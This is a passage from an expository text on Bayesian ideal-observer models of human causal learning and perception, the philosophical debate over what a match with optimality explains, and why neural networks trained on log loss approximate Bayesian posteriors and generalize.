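Causal support fits best in each row, but its lead over ΔP is tiny in two of them. The researchers also rescaled each formula's predictions to maximize its correlation, in case people used the rating scale unevenly. The exact figures therefore matter less than the cases where the formulas predict different patterns.

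One such pattern appeared in the students' ratings of three chemicals that each had a ΔP of 0.4. In samples of 100 injected and 100 uninjected mice, the counts were 40 against 0, 70 against 30, and 100 against 60. Causal power rises across these pairs, from 0.4 to 0.57 to 1, but the students rated the middle chemical significantly lower than either of the others. Causal support predicts this dip because chance produces a difference like 70 against 30 more easily than one like 40 against 0. The chi-squared test, a standard test of whether two things are related, also predicts the dip, and its correlation with the students' ratings was slightly higher, at 0.965. It did much worse on Buehner and Cheng's small samples, at 0.889. The students' ratings therefore show that people respond to the strength of the evidence, but not that they assume a noisy-OR.

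In another experiment, 20 people ranked cards that summarized studies of different sizes. When half of the injected mice and none of the others expressed the gene, 17 people considered a link more likely in the larger studies. When no mouse expressed it, 16 considered a link less likely in the larger studies. The formula gives the same order, with support falling from −1.6 for four mice in each group to −3.9 for fifty. Peter White had earlier asked people for ratings instead of rankings and found no significant effect of the total number of observations. People may notice sample size mainly when they have to rank the studies.

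Causal support can be calculated even when there is no comparison group and ΔP and causal power are undefined. Early doctors often had to judge treatments on such evidence. If a doctor treats one patient and the patient recovers, the probability of the data is 3/4 with a link and 1/2 without one, so the support is 0.41. Support rises to 0.73 after 3 recoveries out of 3, but only to 1.29 after 20 out of 20, because the patients might have recovered anyway. Adding 20 untreated patients who all stay ill raises it to 23.32. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 20 people to rank these four situations and one with no patients, and 15 gave exactly the order that causal support predicts.

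Participants in these experiments did not need to average over all possible strengths to get the order right. A much simpler procedure may give similar answers. *Models of human causal learning* (Beam, 2017) showed that a version of ΔP that weights the two rates differently can estimate causal power.

### A preference for few and strong causes

Causal support treats every causal strength as equally probable before any data are observed. Experiments by Mimi Liljeholm in 2007 suggest that people don't. Participants gave more weight than the formula does to causal power and the base rate, and less to the number of observations.

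In *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008) kept the noisy-OR but replaced the uniform prior with one that favours a small number of strong causes. An extreme version of this prior would assume that the chemical either does nothing or always works, so that w₁ is 1 if there is a link. In the experiment with two mice, this raises the probability of the data given a link from 1/3 to 1/2, which makes the data three times as probable with a link as without one, instead of twice. Under this prior, a single injected mouse that failed to express the gene would rule out the link. Lu and colleagues' prior is milder, but it also lets a learner reach a conclusion from fewer observations when the causes really are strong.

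Lu and colleagues' model covers judgments of both whether a causal link exists and how strong it is, and it accounts for the departures that Liljeholm found. It also explains some small differences between how people judge causes that produce an effect and those that prevent one. They compare their prior to the one for slow motion, and their prior has the same weakness. They tested it against human judgments, which shows what people expect of causes but not how strong or numerous causes actually are.

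A prior of this kind is an inductive bias. *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (Griffiths, 2024) uses the term for the factors other than the data that lead people to favour one hypothesis over another. A "blicket detector" is a box that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Experiments with the detector make such biases easier to study, because the experimenter can control what people know in advance.

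Suppose that the box lights up exactly when it holds at least one blicket. Two objects together light it up, and then one of them lights it up alone. That object must be a blicket, which is enough to explain the first test, so the ideal learner's belief about the other object returns to where it started. If one object in six is a blicket, the probability that the other object is one rises from 17% to 55% after the first test and falls back to 17% after the second. If five in six are blickets, it rises from 83% to 86% and falls back to 83%. After the same observations, the learner should therefore conclude that the other object is probably not a blicket if blickets are rare, and probably is one if they are common.

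In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues studied how prior knowledge affects the causal judgments of children and adults. The adults' judgments matched the Bayesian model quantitatively, while the children's matched it only qualitatively. So the children's results support the ideal learner's general pattern of answers more than its exact probabilities.

### Two questions with different ideals

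The chemical that produced counts of 40 against 0 has higher causal support than the one that produced 70 against 30, but lower causal power. Ranking the first chemical above the second is therefore correct if the question is which chemical is more likely to have an effect, but not if it is which effect is stronger. Both rankings are ideal for the same data, depending on which question the learner is trying to answer.

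The wording of a question can change which ideal model people's answers follow. In some of the experiments on causal power in *From Covariation to Causation*, Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003) asked how likely a mouse not expressing the gene would be to express it after an injection. This probability is w₁, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum note that answers to such questions come closer to causal power. That supports their account, which predicts how the pattern of answers should change with the question. It also makes causal power's poor fit in the table less damaging to Cheng's theory, since some of those ratings may have reflected confidence that a link exists rather than estimates of its strength.

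Experiments on people could not settle which formula was the right norm. Cheng's argument from the allergy test needs no data about how people reason. Supporters of ΔP also had a theoretical argument, that a well-known model of associative learning eventually converges on ΔP as the strength of a cause. According to Buehner and colleagues, most researchers in the field came to accept causal power as the norm, and the dispute with Lober and Shanks was about whether it describes people's judgments. But Luhmann and Ahn (2005), in *The Meaning and Computation of Causal Power*, questioned whether the theory's assumptions ever hold, and Cheng and Novick (2005) replied in its defense. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suspect that the right rule for combining causes depends on the mechanism, which would mean that no single formula is ideal for every cause.

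### When the ideal learner is right about causes

The noisy-OR explains successful judgments only if causes in the world combine as a noisy-OR. Suppose the chemical with a power of 0.5 is used in another laboratory, where no mouse expresses the gene without an injection. The noisy-OR predicts that 50% of injected mice will express it. In a laboratory with a base rate of 90%, the prediction is 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.45, or 95%. Adding the original ΔP of 0.25 to each base rate would instead give 25% and an impossible 115%. If the chemical and the background causes act independently, a learner who uses causal power will predict both rates correctly.

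But if the chemical only amplifies activity that the background causes have already started, it will do nothing in the laboratory where the base rate is zero, and the prediction of 50% will be badly wrong. The learner's arithmetic was correct, but nothing in the original counts indicated that the chemical might work this way.

Estimating causal power also requires that background causes be equally common with and without the candidate cause. Cheng gives the example of someone who notices that mothers who breast-feed are more often absent-minded. Suppose breast-feeding has no effect, but lack of sleep makes half of the mothers who experience it absent-minded, and 80% of breast-feeding mothers and 40% of the others lack sleep. Then 40% of breast-feeding mothers and 20% of the others are absent-minded. The formula gives breast-feeding a power of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, although its true power is zero.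 Assigning the candidate cause at random, as researchers can do with injections in a laboratory, prevents this error on average.

Even when every assumption holds, the ideal learner makes mistakes. Suppose that half of all chemicals have a link to the gene, that all strengths are equally common, and that the learner sees one injected and one uninjected mouse for each chemical. The support is then positive whenever the injected mouse expresses the gene and negative whenever it doesn't, regardless of the uninjected mouse. A learner that infers a link when the support is positive is right for 75% of the chemicals with a link and 50% of those without one. Its overall accuracy is 62.5%, the highest that any rule can achieve from these two mice.

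If only one chemical in ten has a link, the same answers are right 52.5% of the time. The ideal learner for that world needs evidence favoring a link by more than 9 to 1 before believing in one, and two mice can provide at most 2 to 1. It therefore always answers "no link" after two mice and is right 90% of the time, but it never identifies a chemical that has a link.

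## What a match with the ideal explains

A learner that answers "no link" after every pair of mice is ideal for a world where only one chemical in ten has a link. A machine that can only print "no link" gives the same answers and is also right 90% of the time in that world, but it would be odd to say that it prints "no link" because that is the best answer. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what a match with the ideal explains, and most of their dispute concerns Bayesian models of the human mind.

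### What the system computes and why it works

Zednik and Jäkel (2016), in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, use a simple laboratory task as an example. A person sees a white bar on a black screen and has to say whether it belongs to category A or B, which are equally common. Bar lengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 10 cm for A and 12 cm for B, and a standard deviation of 1 cm for both. If all mistakes are equally bad, the ideal observer answers "A" below 11 cm and "B" above it, and is right about 84% of the time.

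Suppose a person also switches from "A" to "B" at 11 cm. A plain description of this behaviour would predict the person's answers as well as the ideal observer does. The ideal observer also explains why 11 cm is the best switch point. A bar of that length is equally likely to come from either category, so switching anywhere else would cause more mistakes. The ideal observer also predicts what a well-adapted person should do in a different task. If A-bars became three times as common as B-bars, the best switch point would move to about 11.55 cm.

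Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, distinguish descriptive, mechanistic and normative models, which are used to answer "what", "how" and "why" questions respectively. The same model can serve more than one purpose, so they think classifying it requires knowing which question it is meant to answer. For example, "Switch at 11 cm" is descriptive when it summarizes someone's answers and normative when it is the solution to the bar problem.

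Geurts, Chetverikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Optimality is critical when it comes to testing computation-level hypotheses* that the normative question is indispensable because it lets researchers test hypotheses about the brain's computational goals and offers insights "simply inaccessible" to purely descriptive alternatives. The orientation experiment supports part of this. A descriptive model could record that people see noisy patterns as closer to vertical or horizontal than they are, but it would give researchers no reason to look for the cause in photographs of natural scenes.

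Still, a match with the ideal doesn't unambiguously reveal an observer's goal. Someone who calls every car photograph a real car may be avoiding a dangerous mistake, or may live where scale models are very rare. In *Discarding Optimality*, Simen and Balci (2019) more modestly defend one particular hypothesis, that observers maximize the reward they earn per unit of time, because it has proved useful in research.

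### Whether anything selected the behaviour

The philosopher David Danks objected in 2008 that showing a behaviour to be optimal doesn't show why it occurs. People might behave optimally by historical accident, or because they have no other options, like the machine that can only print "no link". Danks and Eberhardt (2009) built on this objection in *Explaining norms and norms explained*, arguing that a teleological explanation, which explains a behaviour by its purpose, requires the norm to have helped cause the behaviour. They also denied that Bayesian inference has an uncontroversial independent justification as the norm.

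Suppose a bar-sorting device makes the fewest mistakes when it switches at 11 cm, and a factory makes 100 of these devices with random switch points between 8 and 14 cm. If the factory ships them all, any device that switches at 11 cm is optimal by luck. But if it tests all 100 and ships only the most accurate, the fact that 11 cm is optimal helps explain why the shipped device switches near there.

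For human abilities, evolution is the obvious candidate for the factory's test. Reijula, in *How could a rational analysis model explain?*, doubts that it is enough, because natural selection requires only an advantage over the available competitors and doesn't guarantee the best possible solution. Zednik and Jäkel instead call rationality a red herring and treat the ideal observer as a point of reference for research. They avoid Danks's objection by giving up the claim that optimality explains the behaviour.

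A better reply separates two questions. To explain why a device switches at 11 cm, we need to know its history. To explain why it is right 84% of the time, we need only its switch point and the two distributions of lengths, so the lucky device is as reliable as the selected one. The history matters again when someone wants to rely on the next device, which will probably be good if the factory tests for accuracy but probably not if it ships everything. For a learned model, training is the natural candidate for the selecting process.

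### Whether an explanation can leave out the mechanism

In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love accused some researchers of "Bayesian Fundamentalism", the view that optimality can explain behaviour without any account of the mechanism. They feared a return to behaviourism, which treated mental and neural mechanisms as irrelevant. Nick Chater and several other Bayesian modellers replied that nobody held this view.

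In the bar task, the ideal observer doesn't specify how a person reaches an answer. One person might remember a length of 11 cm and compare each bar with it. Another might work out the probability of each category and choose the more probable one. They would give the same answers, so only evidence from inside their heads or a change in the task could reveal the difference.

Zednik and Jäkel reply that the ideal observer is the first step of a search through all three of Marr's levels. Researchers can treat the mathematics of the ideal as a hypothesis about the algorithm, borrow an algorithm from statistics or machine learning, or start with one that already has support in psychology. For example, some researchers have proposed that people approximate Bayesian inference by comparing a new item with remembered examples, which doesn't require explicit use of Bayes' rule. Researchers then ask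 how neurons could carry out the algorithm. A neuron's firing rate might represent the logarithm of a probability, or the activity of a group of neurons might represent random samples from a distribution. Experiments can then test these proposals.

This answers the charge that Bayesian researchers ignore mechanisms. It also concedes a good deal to Jones and Love, because it treats the ideal observer as a guide to finding an explanation. Zednik and Jäkel doubt that the ideal alone is a complete explanation. They admit that the search is not guaranteed to succeed and has had few successes outside visual perception, perceptual decisions and category learning.

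### People who fall short of the ideal

A match with the ideal observer has to be shown before the ideal can explain it. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviews eight classes of perceptual decisions and finds reports of suboptimal performance in all of them. For instance, people's answers often depend on their previous answer, even when the trials are independent.

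They also reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted 45 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise. Each person completed four sessions of 480 trials, and in 57 of the 68 sessions the answers were significantly biased towards one direction. In tasks like this, the group average is usually close to optimal because opposite biases cancel out. A preference for one response key could not fully explain such biases, because 12 of 21 people were still significantly biased in another experiment, where they learned which key meant which answer only after seeing the stimulus.

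A bias may reduce accuracy only slightly. Someone who switches at 11.5 cm in the bar task is right about 81% of the time, compared with 84% for the ideal observer. A score near the ideal is therefore weak evidence that a system follows the ideal procedure.

Rahnev and Denison conclude that general statements about whether human perception is optimal are meaningless, because the answer depends on what the researcher assumes. In the extreme case, a person who closes their eyes and guesses would count as optimal, since no one can do better without evidence. They recommend testing the likelihood, the prior and the costs as thoroughly as the rule for choosing an answer. But they find comparison with the optimum "immensely helpful" within a specific model.

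In a commentary on their review, Booth goes further, claiming that departures from optimality need no explanation and can't help us understand mechanisms. This seems too strong. When adding the eye's optics to an ideal observer raises a person's efficiency relative to it, researchers learn that some of the information was lost in the optics.

### Assumptions chosen after the fact

When a person's answers don't match the ideal, a researcher can also change the specification until they match. Zednik and Jäkel describe four ways of doing this, which they call tweaks. All four apply to the bar task.

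We can revise an ideal-observer model in four ways when it doesn't match a person's answers. The first adds a limitation, such as noise in the person's perception of length, which explains why answers vary for bars near 11 cm. The second supposes that the person is adapted to a different environment, where short bars are more common. The third gives the person a mistaken prior or unusual costs, without claiming that these suit any environment. The fourth gives up optimality and adds an approximation or some random responses.

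Different combinations of these options can predict the same behaviour. A switch point of 11.5 cm is optimal if the person believes that 73% of bars are A-bars. It is also optimal if they believe the categories are equally common but consider calling an A-bar "B" about 2.7 times as bad as the opposite mistake. We can't tell from the person's answers which account is right. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that this freedom turns Bayesian models into unfalsifiable "just-so stories". A year later, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis added that modellers had reported the tasks that fit their models and left out others that didn't.

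The best-known disputed case is the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Logically, only the vowel and the odd number could reveal a violation, but fewer than 10% of people choose exactly those two. Most choose the vowel and the even number.

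Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that this choice is close to optimal. Reijula explains that in their model, people are trying to find out whether vowels and even numbers are related, and they turn over the cards that should reduce their uncertainty most. The best choice depends on how common vowels and even numbers are, and the model fits people's choices very well with rates of 22% and 27%. Someone who gives the rule a 50% chance of holding has 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as in a fair coin toss. If 90% of vowels have an even number on the back when the rule holds, turning over the even number removes about 0.20 bits on average, and turning over the odd number removes only 0.07.

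But 5 of the 26 letters are vowels, and half of all whole numbers are even. At those rates, the odd number removes about 0.045 bits of uncertainty and the even number only 0.022, so the model no longer ranks the popular choice higher. Oaksford and Chater respond that the properties people reason about are usually rare, and that people bring this expectation to the task. Reijula objects that they supported this assumption with intuitively plausible arguments and did not measure how common the relevant properties are. Later experiments that varied the rates and the wording were inconclusive.

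In 2012, Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis that Bayesian modellers rarely aim to show that people perform optimally. In 2015, Noah Goodman and several colleagues replied to Marcus and Davis that "an optimal analysis is not *the* optimal analysis for a task". On this view, the modeller proposes assumptions, derives what would be optimal under them, and tests the assumptions and the derived optimum together. Zednik and Jäkel add that two specifications that fit behaviour equally well may suggest different algorithms, which experiments can then distinguish.

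These replies successfully defend Bayesian models as testable hypotheses. But a modeller who doesn't claim that people perform optimally can't use optimality to explain why people succeed. As Zednik and Jäkel themselves complain, other prominent Bayesian papers do claim that behaviour is optimal.

### What the complete class theorem allows

The worry about fitting has a precise mathematical form. One procedure dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Wald (1947) showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for any procedure there is one that is Bayes-optimal for some prior and does at least as well in every state. Broader versions of this result, known as the complete class theorem, give conditions under which every undominated procedure is either Bayes-optimal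 for some prior or a limit of such procedures.

In the car example, the background is blurred in 90% of photographs of scale models and 10% of photographs of real cars. Only four fixed rules can turn this clue into an answer.

| Rule | Errors on real cars | Errors on models | Prior probability of "model" that makes the rule optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "real car" | 0% | 100% | 0.1 or less |
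| Answer "model" if blurred | 10% | 10% | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Always answer "model" | 100% | 0% | 0.9 or more |
| Answer "model" if sharp | 90% | 90% | None |

The theorem's proof can be pictured on a graph in which each rule is a point whose coordinates are its two error rates. An observer can choose between rules at random, so the available procedures fill the region between the four points. A procedure that no other dominates must lie on the region's lower left edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the prior for which the procedure is optimal.

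Rahnev and Denison put the theorem too strongly when they write that a prior exists for any decision rule. No prior makes it optimal to answer "model" when the background is sharp and "real car" when it is blurred. But three of the four rules are optimal for some prior, including the two that ignore the photograph. So finding a prior that makes a behaviour optimal shows little more than that no other procedure dominates it.

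### Two specifications with the same behaviour

Even when a behaviour is clearly sensible, it may not reveal the problem it solves. Suppose an observer estimates a hidden quantity from one noisy measurement m. The prior is Gaussian with a mean of zero and variance σ_p², the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and the loss is the squared error. The best estimate is

ŝ = m × σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ²)

If the prior variance is 4 and the noise variance is 1, the observer should multiply each measurement by 4/5, or 0.8. If the variances are 8 and 2, the multiplier is 8/10, which is also 0.8. Both ideal observers respond identically to every measurement, so we can't distinguish them by their responses to known measurements, however many we collect.

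The two situations also differ in average squared error, which is 0.8 in the first and 1.6 in the second, so the same computation is more reliable in the first. An experimenter can find out which specification is right by measuring the same object many times and calculating the variance of the measurements. If it is 1, the specification with a noise variance of 2 is wrong. The multiplier of 0.8 then implies a prior variance of 4, which the experimenter can check by surveying the environment. If the noise is inside the observer, the experimenter can estimate it from how much the responses vary when the same object appears repeatedly. The variance of the responses should be 0.64 in the first case and 1.28 in the second.

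Every multiplier between 0 and 1 is optimal for some ratio of the two variances. A multiplier of exactly 1, which means reporting the raw measurement, is the limit as the prior widens. The rule for combining sight and touch is a similar case, because it treats every height as equally probable. As Zednik and Jäkel note, Ernst and Banks derived it without using a prior or a cost function. A multiplier of 1.2 isn't optimal for any prior. When the true value is s, its average squared error is 1.44σ² + 0.04s², which is always larger than the σ² from reporting the raw measurement.

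### What kind of explanation this is

Some philosophers hold that explanations in neuroscience must describe causes. David Kaplan and Carl Craver, for example, require the parts of a model to correspond to parts of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. An ideal observer derived only from the environment doesn't meet this requirement, although evidence about a system's internal states might show that the system's steps correspond to those of the ideal. Danks and Eberhardt's condition is also causal, but it concerns the history that produced the behaviour.

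Other philosophers accept explanations that aren't causal. Collin Rice (2015), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that optimality models can explain by showing how the best strategy depends on constraints and trade-offs, even if they don't describe the process that led to it. Mazviita Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations*, argues that when neuroscientists explain why the brain uses a certain computation by how efficiently it encodes information, the explanation doesn't depend on the details of the mechanism.

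Reijula accepts that an explanation can be non-causal but asks what the ideal observer explains. In Reijula's account, explaining something means showing how it would have been different if something else had been different. In the bar task, the best switch point would be 11.55 cm if A-bars were three times as common. This is true even if nobody does the task, so it explains something about the task but nothing about people. To explain a person's behaviour, a researcher would have to show that the person's switch point also moves when the proportions change. Reijula thinks many rational analyses lack this evidence and are better understood as models of the opportunities an environment offers.

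In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) explains successful behaviour through what a system's internal states represent. A driver assistance system might brake in time because one of its internal states correctly tracks the distance to the car ahead, and brake too late when that state is wrong. This explains the system's success even if the state isn't the best possible estimate. The ideal observer would answer a further question, why the system isn't right more often, by showing how accurate the available evidence allows it to be.

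### Conditions for a normative explanation

To explain a system's successful behaviour by its match with the ideal, a researcher should fix the ideal's assumptions without using that behaviour. Ernst and Banks measured each sense separately before predicting the weights. Girshick and her colleagues took their prior from photographs, and in 2003 Zhiyong Yang and Dale Purves measured distances in everyday scenes with a laser scanner before explaining some illusions of visual space. The prior for slow motion had no such support in 2002, and later tests have challenged it. Rahnev and Denison report that fast movement at low contrast can appear faster than it is, the opposite of what the prior predicts.

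An explanation of why people behave this way should also include evidence that some process favoured the behaviour because it reduced errors. None of these perceptual experiments provides that evidence directly. They tested adults whose habits might have come from evolution, learning or both, so they better explain why the behaviour works than why people have it.

Finally, the ideal should predict the behaviour better than a plausible rival does. Rahnev and Denison recommend deriving alternative decision rules and comparing their fit with the optimal rule's. The comparison is useful only where the predictions differ. For sight and touch, the thresholds are informative mainly when the two senses are about equally precise. If both have a threshold of 8.5%, combining them optimally lowers it to 6%, while relying on one sense leaves it at 8.5%. By this standard, the students' ratings of chemicals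 don't support the noisy-OR, because the chi-squared test predicted them slightly better.

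## How training can reach an ideal that no one wrote down

The perceptual experiments could not show which process gave people their near-ideal habits, but for a neural network we know the process is training. When the training objective is the log loss or the squared error, a short proof connects that objective to the ideal observer.

### Why the true probabilities have the lowest log loss

Suppose a network outputs a probability that a photograph shows a model car. Its log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer. A network that outputs 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the photograph shows a model car and 2.30 if it shows a real one.

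Let p be the true probability of each answer given the evidence, and q the network's probability. The expected log loss is −Σ p ln q, where the sum runs over the possible answers. We can split it into two parts:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln (p / q)

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution. It doesn't contain q, so nothing the network does can change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the truth. For every positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only when t is 1. Therefore

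Σ p ln (q / p) ≤ Σ p (q / p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

The divergence is the left-hand side with its sign reversed, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the true conditional probabilities. This holds for each photograph, so it also holds for the average over all of them.

In the car example, 180 of the 260 photographs with blurred backgrounds show model cars. The expected loss on these photographs is 0.781 if the network outputs 0.9, and 0.693 if it outputs 0.5. The loss reaches its minimum, the entropy of 0.617, only when the output is about 0.69, the posterior probability. Nobody has to tell the network how common model cars are or how often their backgrounds are blurred, because the labelled data already has the right proportions.

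For the squared error, the expected loss of an estimate f also has two parts:

E[(y − f)² | x] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − f)²

The estimate affects only the second part, which is zero when f is the posterior mean. So the best possible distance network outputs the posterior mean, even though its developers never derived it. If y is 1 for a model car and 0 for a real car, the posterior mean is the posterior probability that the car is a model.

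In *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, Richard and Lippmann (1991) proved both results for classifiers with any number of classes. They credit Duda and Hart (1973) with the squared-error result for two classes. A conventional Bayesian classifier estimates the prior and the likelihood separately and then combines them, whereas a network estimates the posterior directly. Richard and Lippmann pointed out that an output far from 0 and 1 may just mean that the classes overlap, as they do for cars with blurred backgrounds. At the time, people often took such an output as a sign that the network needed more training. If mistaking a real car for a model becomes ten times as bad as the opposite mistake, an engineer can still use the network's 0.69 and change only the rule that turns it into a decision.

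### Learning to predict a coin

The same proof covers networks that have to learn while in use. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, analysed training on sequences from many different problems. The training program picks a problem θ with probability P(θ), generates a sequence τ from it, and adjusts the network to lower its log loss on each successive symbol. The network never receives θ. Averaged over the problems, a sequence has probability

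P(τ) = Σ P(θ) P(τ | θ)

By the proof above, the expected loss is lowest when the network's predictions follow this mixture. At that minimum, the network makes Bayesian predictions, even though the training program doesn't include Bayes' rule. Its prediction for the next symbol is the average of the predictions under each problem, weighted by the problems' posterior probabilities given the symbols so far.

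Suppose each problem is a coin with its own probability w of landing heads, and all values of w from 0 to 1 are equally common. The network sees four flips, three of which are heads. The observed frequency is 3/4, but the best prediction for the next flip is

∫ w⁴(1 − w) dw / ∫ w³(1 − w) dw = (1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6

The general rule for the probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), and counting gives the same result. In 30,000 sequences of five flips, each from a new coin, about 6,000 have three heads in the first four flips, and about 4,000 of those continue with heads. This fraction, 4/6, is below 3/4 because some of the coins were close to fair and happened to land heads three times. For these sequences, predicting 3/4 gives an expected log loss of 0.654, compared with 0.637 for 4/6. After four heads in a row, the observed frequency is 1, and a network that predicted 1 would have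 an infinite loss if the next flip were tails.

The best prediction depends on the coins in the training data. If half were fair and half had heads on both sides, a single tail would prove the coin fair, so after three heads in four flips the best prediction would be 1/2.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which updates its memory after each flip, on 100,000 sequences of ten coin flips. An ideal observer needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen, so heads-then-tails should leave it in the same state as tails-then-heads. When the researchers plotted the network's memory states, they found a grid very similar to the one formed by these pairs of counts.

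After training, the network's parameters stay fixed and only its memory changes from flip to flip. Its predictions still improve with the examples in the input, which researchers call in-context learning. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that large language models, which train by predicting the next piece of text, also acquire this ability, and that it can be viewed as a form of meta-learning. Although we could write down P(θ) for the coins, nobody can write it down for the problems that occur in trillions of words of text.

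### Three gaps between the minimum and the network

The proofs describe the lowest possible expected loss. According to Richard and Lippmann, an actual network may not reach it because the network is the wrong size, the search for good parameters is imperfect, or there is too little data.

A network can only compute functions that some setting of its parameters produces. In the extreme case, if a network gives every car photograph the same probability of showing a model car, the best value is 0.2, the overall proportion of model cars, and the expected log loss is 0.50. A network that responds to blur can reach 0.25. Similarly, the coin network needs enough memory to keep the different counts apart.

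Even if a good setting of the parameters exists, training may not find it. Training changes the parameters a little at a time, so it can get stuck where every small change raises the loss, even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that a network trained on many problems becomes a Bayes-optimal predictor if it is expressive enough for a good setting to exist and training fully converges. It cites earlier experiments in which recurrent networks and transformers (the architecture behind most language models) reached Bayes-optimal prediction.

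The remaining gap is between the sample and the population. Suppose a network can respond only to blur, and its training data contain ten photographs with blurred backgrounds, nine of which happen to show models. An output of 0.9 gives the lowest loss on this sample, but its expected loss on new photographs is 0.78 instead of 0.62. A larger sample would reduce this error.

But real photographs differ in thousands of details, and a large network can tell them all apart. It can therefore reach a training loss of almost zero by giving each training photograph's recorded label a probability close to 1. This follows from applying the log-loss proof to the sample instead of the population, since each photograph in the sample has only one label. The network's answers for all other photographs could be anything. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The obvious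 next number is 5, but the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also produces the first four numbers and then gives 29.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary training can fit a sample without learning anything useful about new cases. They trained networks on CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They then trained the same kinds of network again after replacing every training label with a random one. The table gives the results for two of the networks, trained without any of the usual techniques for preventing overfitting. Inception is a convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns all over a picture. The perceptron has three layers of 512 units and no such built-in structure.

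| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Perceptron | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Perceptron | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why this was a problem for statistical learning theory. In the classical theory, if the class of functions a learner can choose from is limited enough, and the training sample is large enough, the training error is probably close to the true error for every function in the class. Low training error is then good evidence of low error on new cases. But if the class contains functions that fit any set of labels, the theory provides no such guarantee.

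The guarantee can't be saved by supposing that training reaches only a small part of the class, because in the experiment training did reach functions that fit random labels. The usual techniques for preventing overfitting don't explain the success either. With two of them, random cropping of the pictures and a penalty on large parameters, Inception's test accuracy was 89.05%, only slightly better than without them.

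The ideal observer for the population gives a standard for judging which of two networks is better, but it does not explain why training on true labels leads to the better one. Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fit the whole training set, but their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the proportion of random labels rose. So ordinary training can produce a network that classifies all the correctly labelled training pictures correctly but does poorly on new ones. Its performance on those training pictures does not distinguish it from a network that generalizes well.

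A perfect training score can even show that a network has departed from the ideal. The ideal observer for the car photographs is wrong 10% of the time. If a network with the same evidence correctly labels every photograph in a large training set, it must have learned some accidents of the sample, and its expected error on new photographs is still at least 10%. With random labels, the ideal observer would give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, so Inception's test accuracy of 9.78% is about as high as anyone could expect. But it got its perfect training score by memorizing the random labels.

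### A built-in preference for simple functions

When many functions fit the data equally well, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with linear models, for which stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, always finds a solution with small weights.

Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes them equally, so they end up at 1 and 1. For a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model then predicts 1, while weights of 2 and 0, which also fit the training example, would predict 2. Which prediction the model makes depends on the training method, and nothing in the data shows that this prediction is correct.

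A bias can also come from how parameters map to functions. For example, a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, might answer "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. Each of its three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, 16 give the same answer to every input, and the other 11 each produce a different function. Suppose the training data show that the answer is "no" when both inputs are 0 and when only the first is 1. Fifteen settings fit these data, and 12 of them always answer "no". If training were equally likely to end at any of the fifteen, it would produce this simple rule 80% of the time, although no one specified a preference for simple rules.

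*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) claims that large networks also favour simple functions, although they are much more complicated and real training does not pick their settings at random.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think that explanations of this kind leave a gap. In the classical theory, a class of functions is "simple" if it can't fit every possible set of labels, and a theorem connects this property to generalization whether or not the world is simple. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalization. They also argue that a function's simplicity depends on how we describe it. Counting parameters, for instance, is a poor guide to flexibility, because the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but can fit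 any labelling of some arbitrarily large sets of points.

The objection is compatible with networks preferring simple functions, but it shows that this preference explains their success only if the functions we want them to learn are simple in the same sense. That is a claim about the world, like the claim that slow motion is more common than fast motion, and it needs its own evidence. The preference then acts as a prior, and the network is reliable to the extent that this prior matches the environment. So this explanation resembles an ideal-observer explanation, except that the prior comes from the architecture and the training method instead of a stated specification.

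### An ideal learner for every computable sequence

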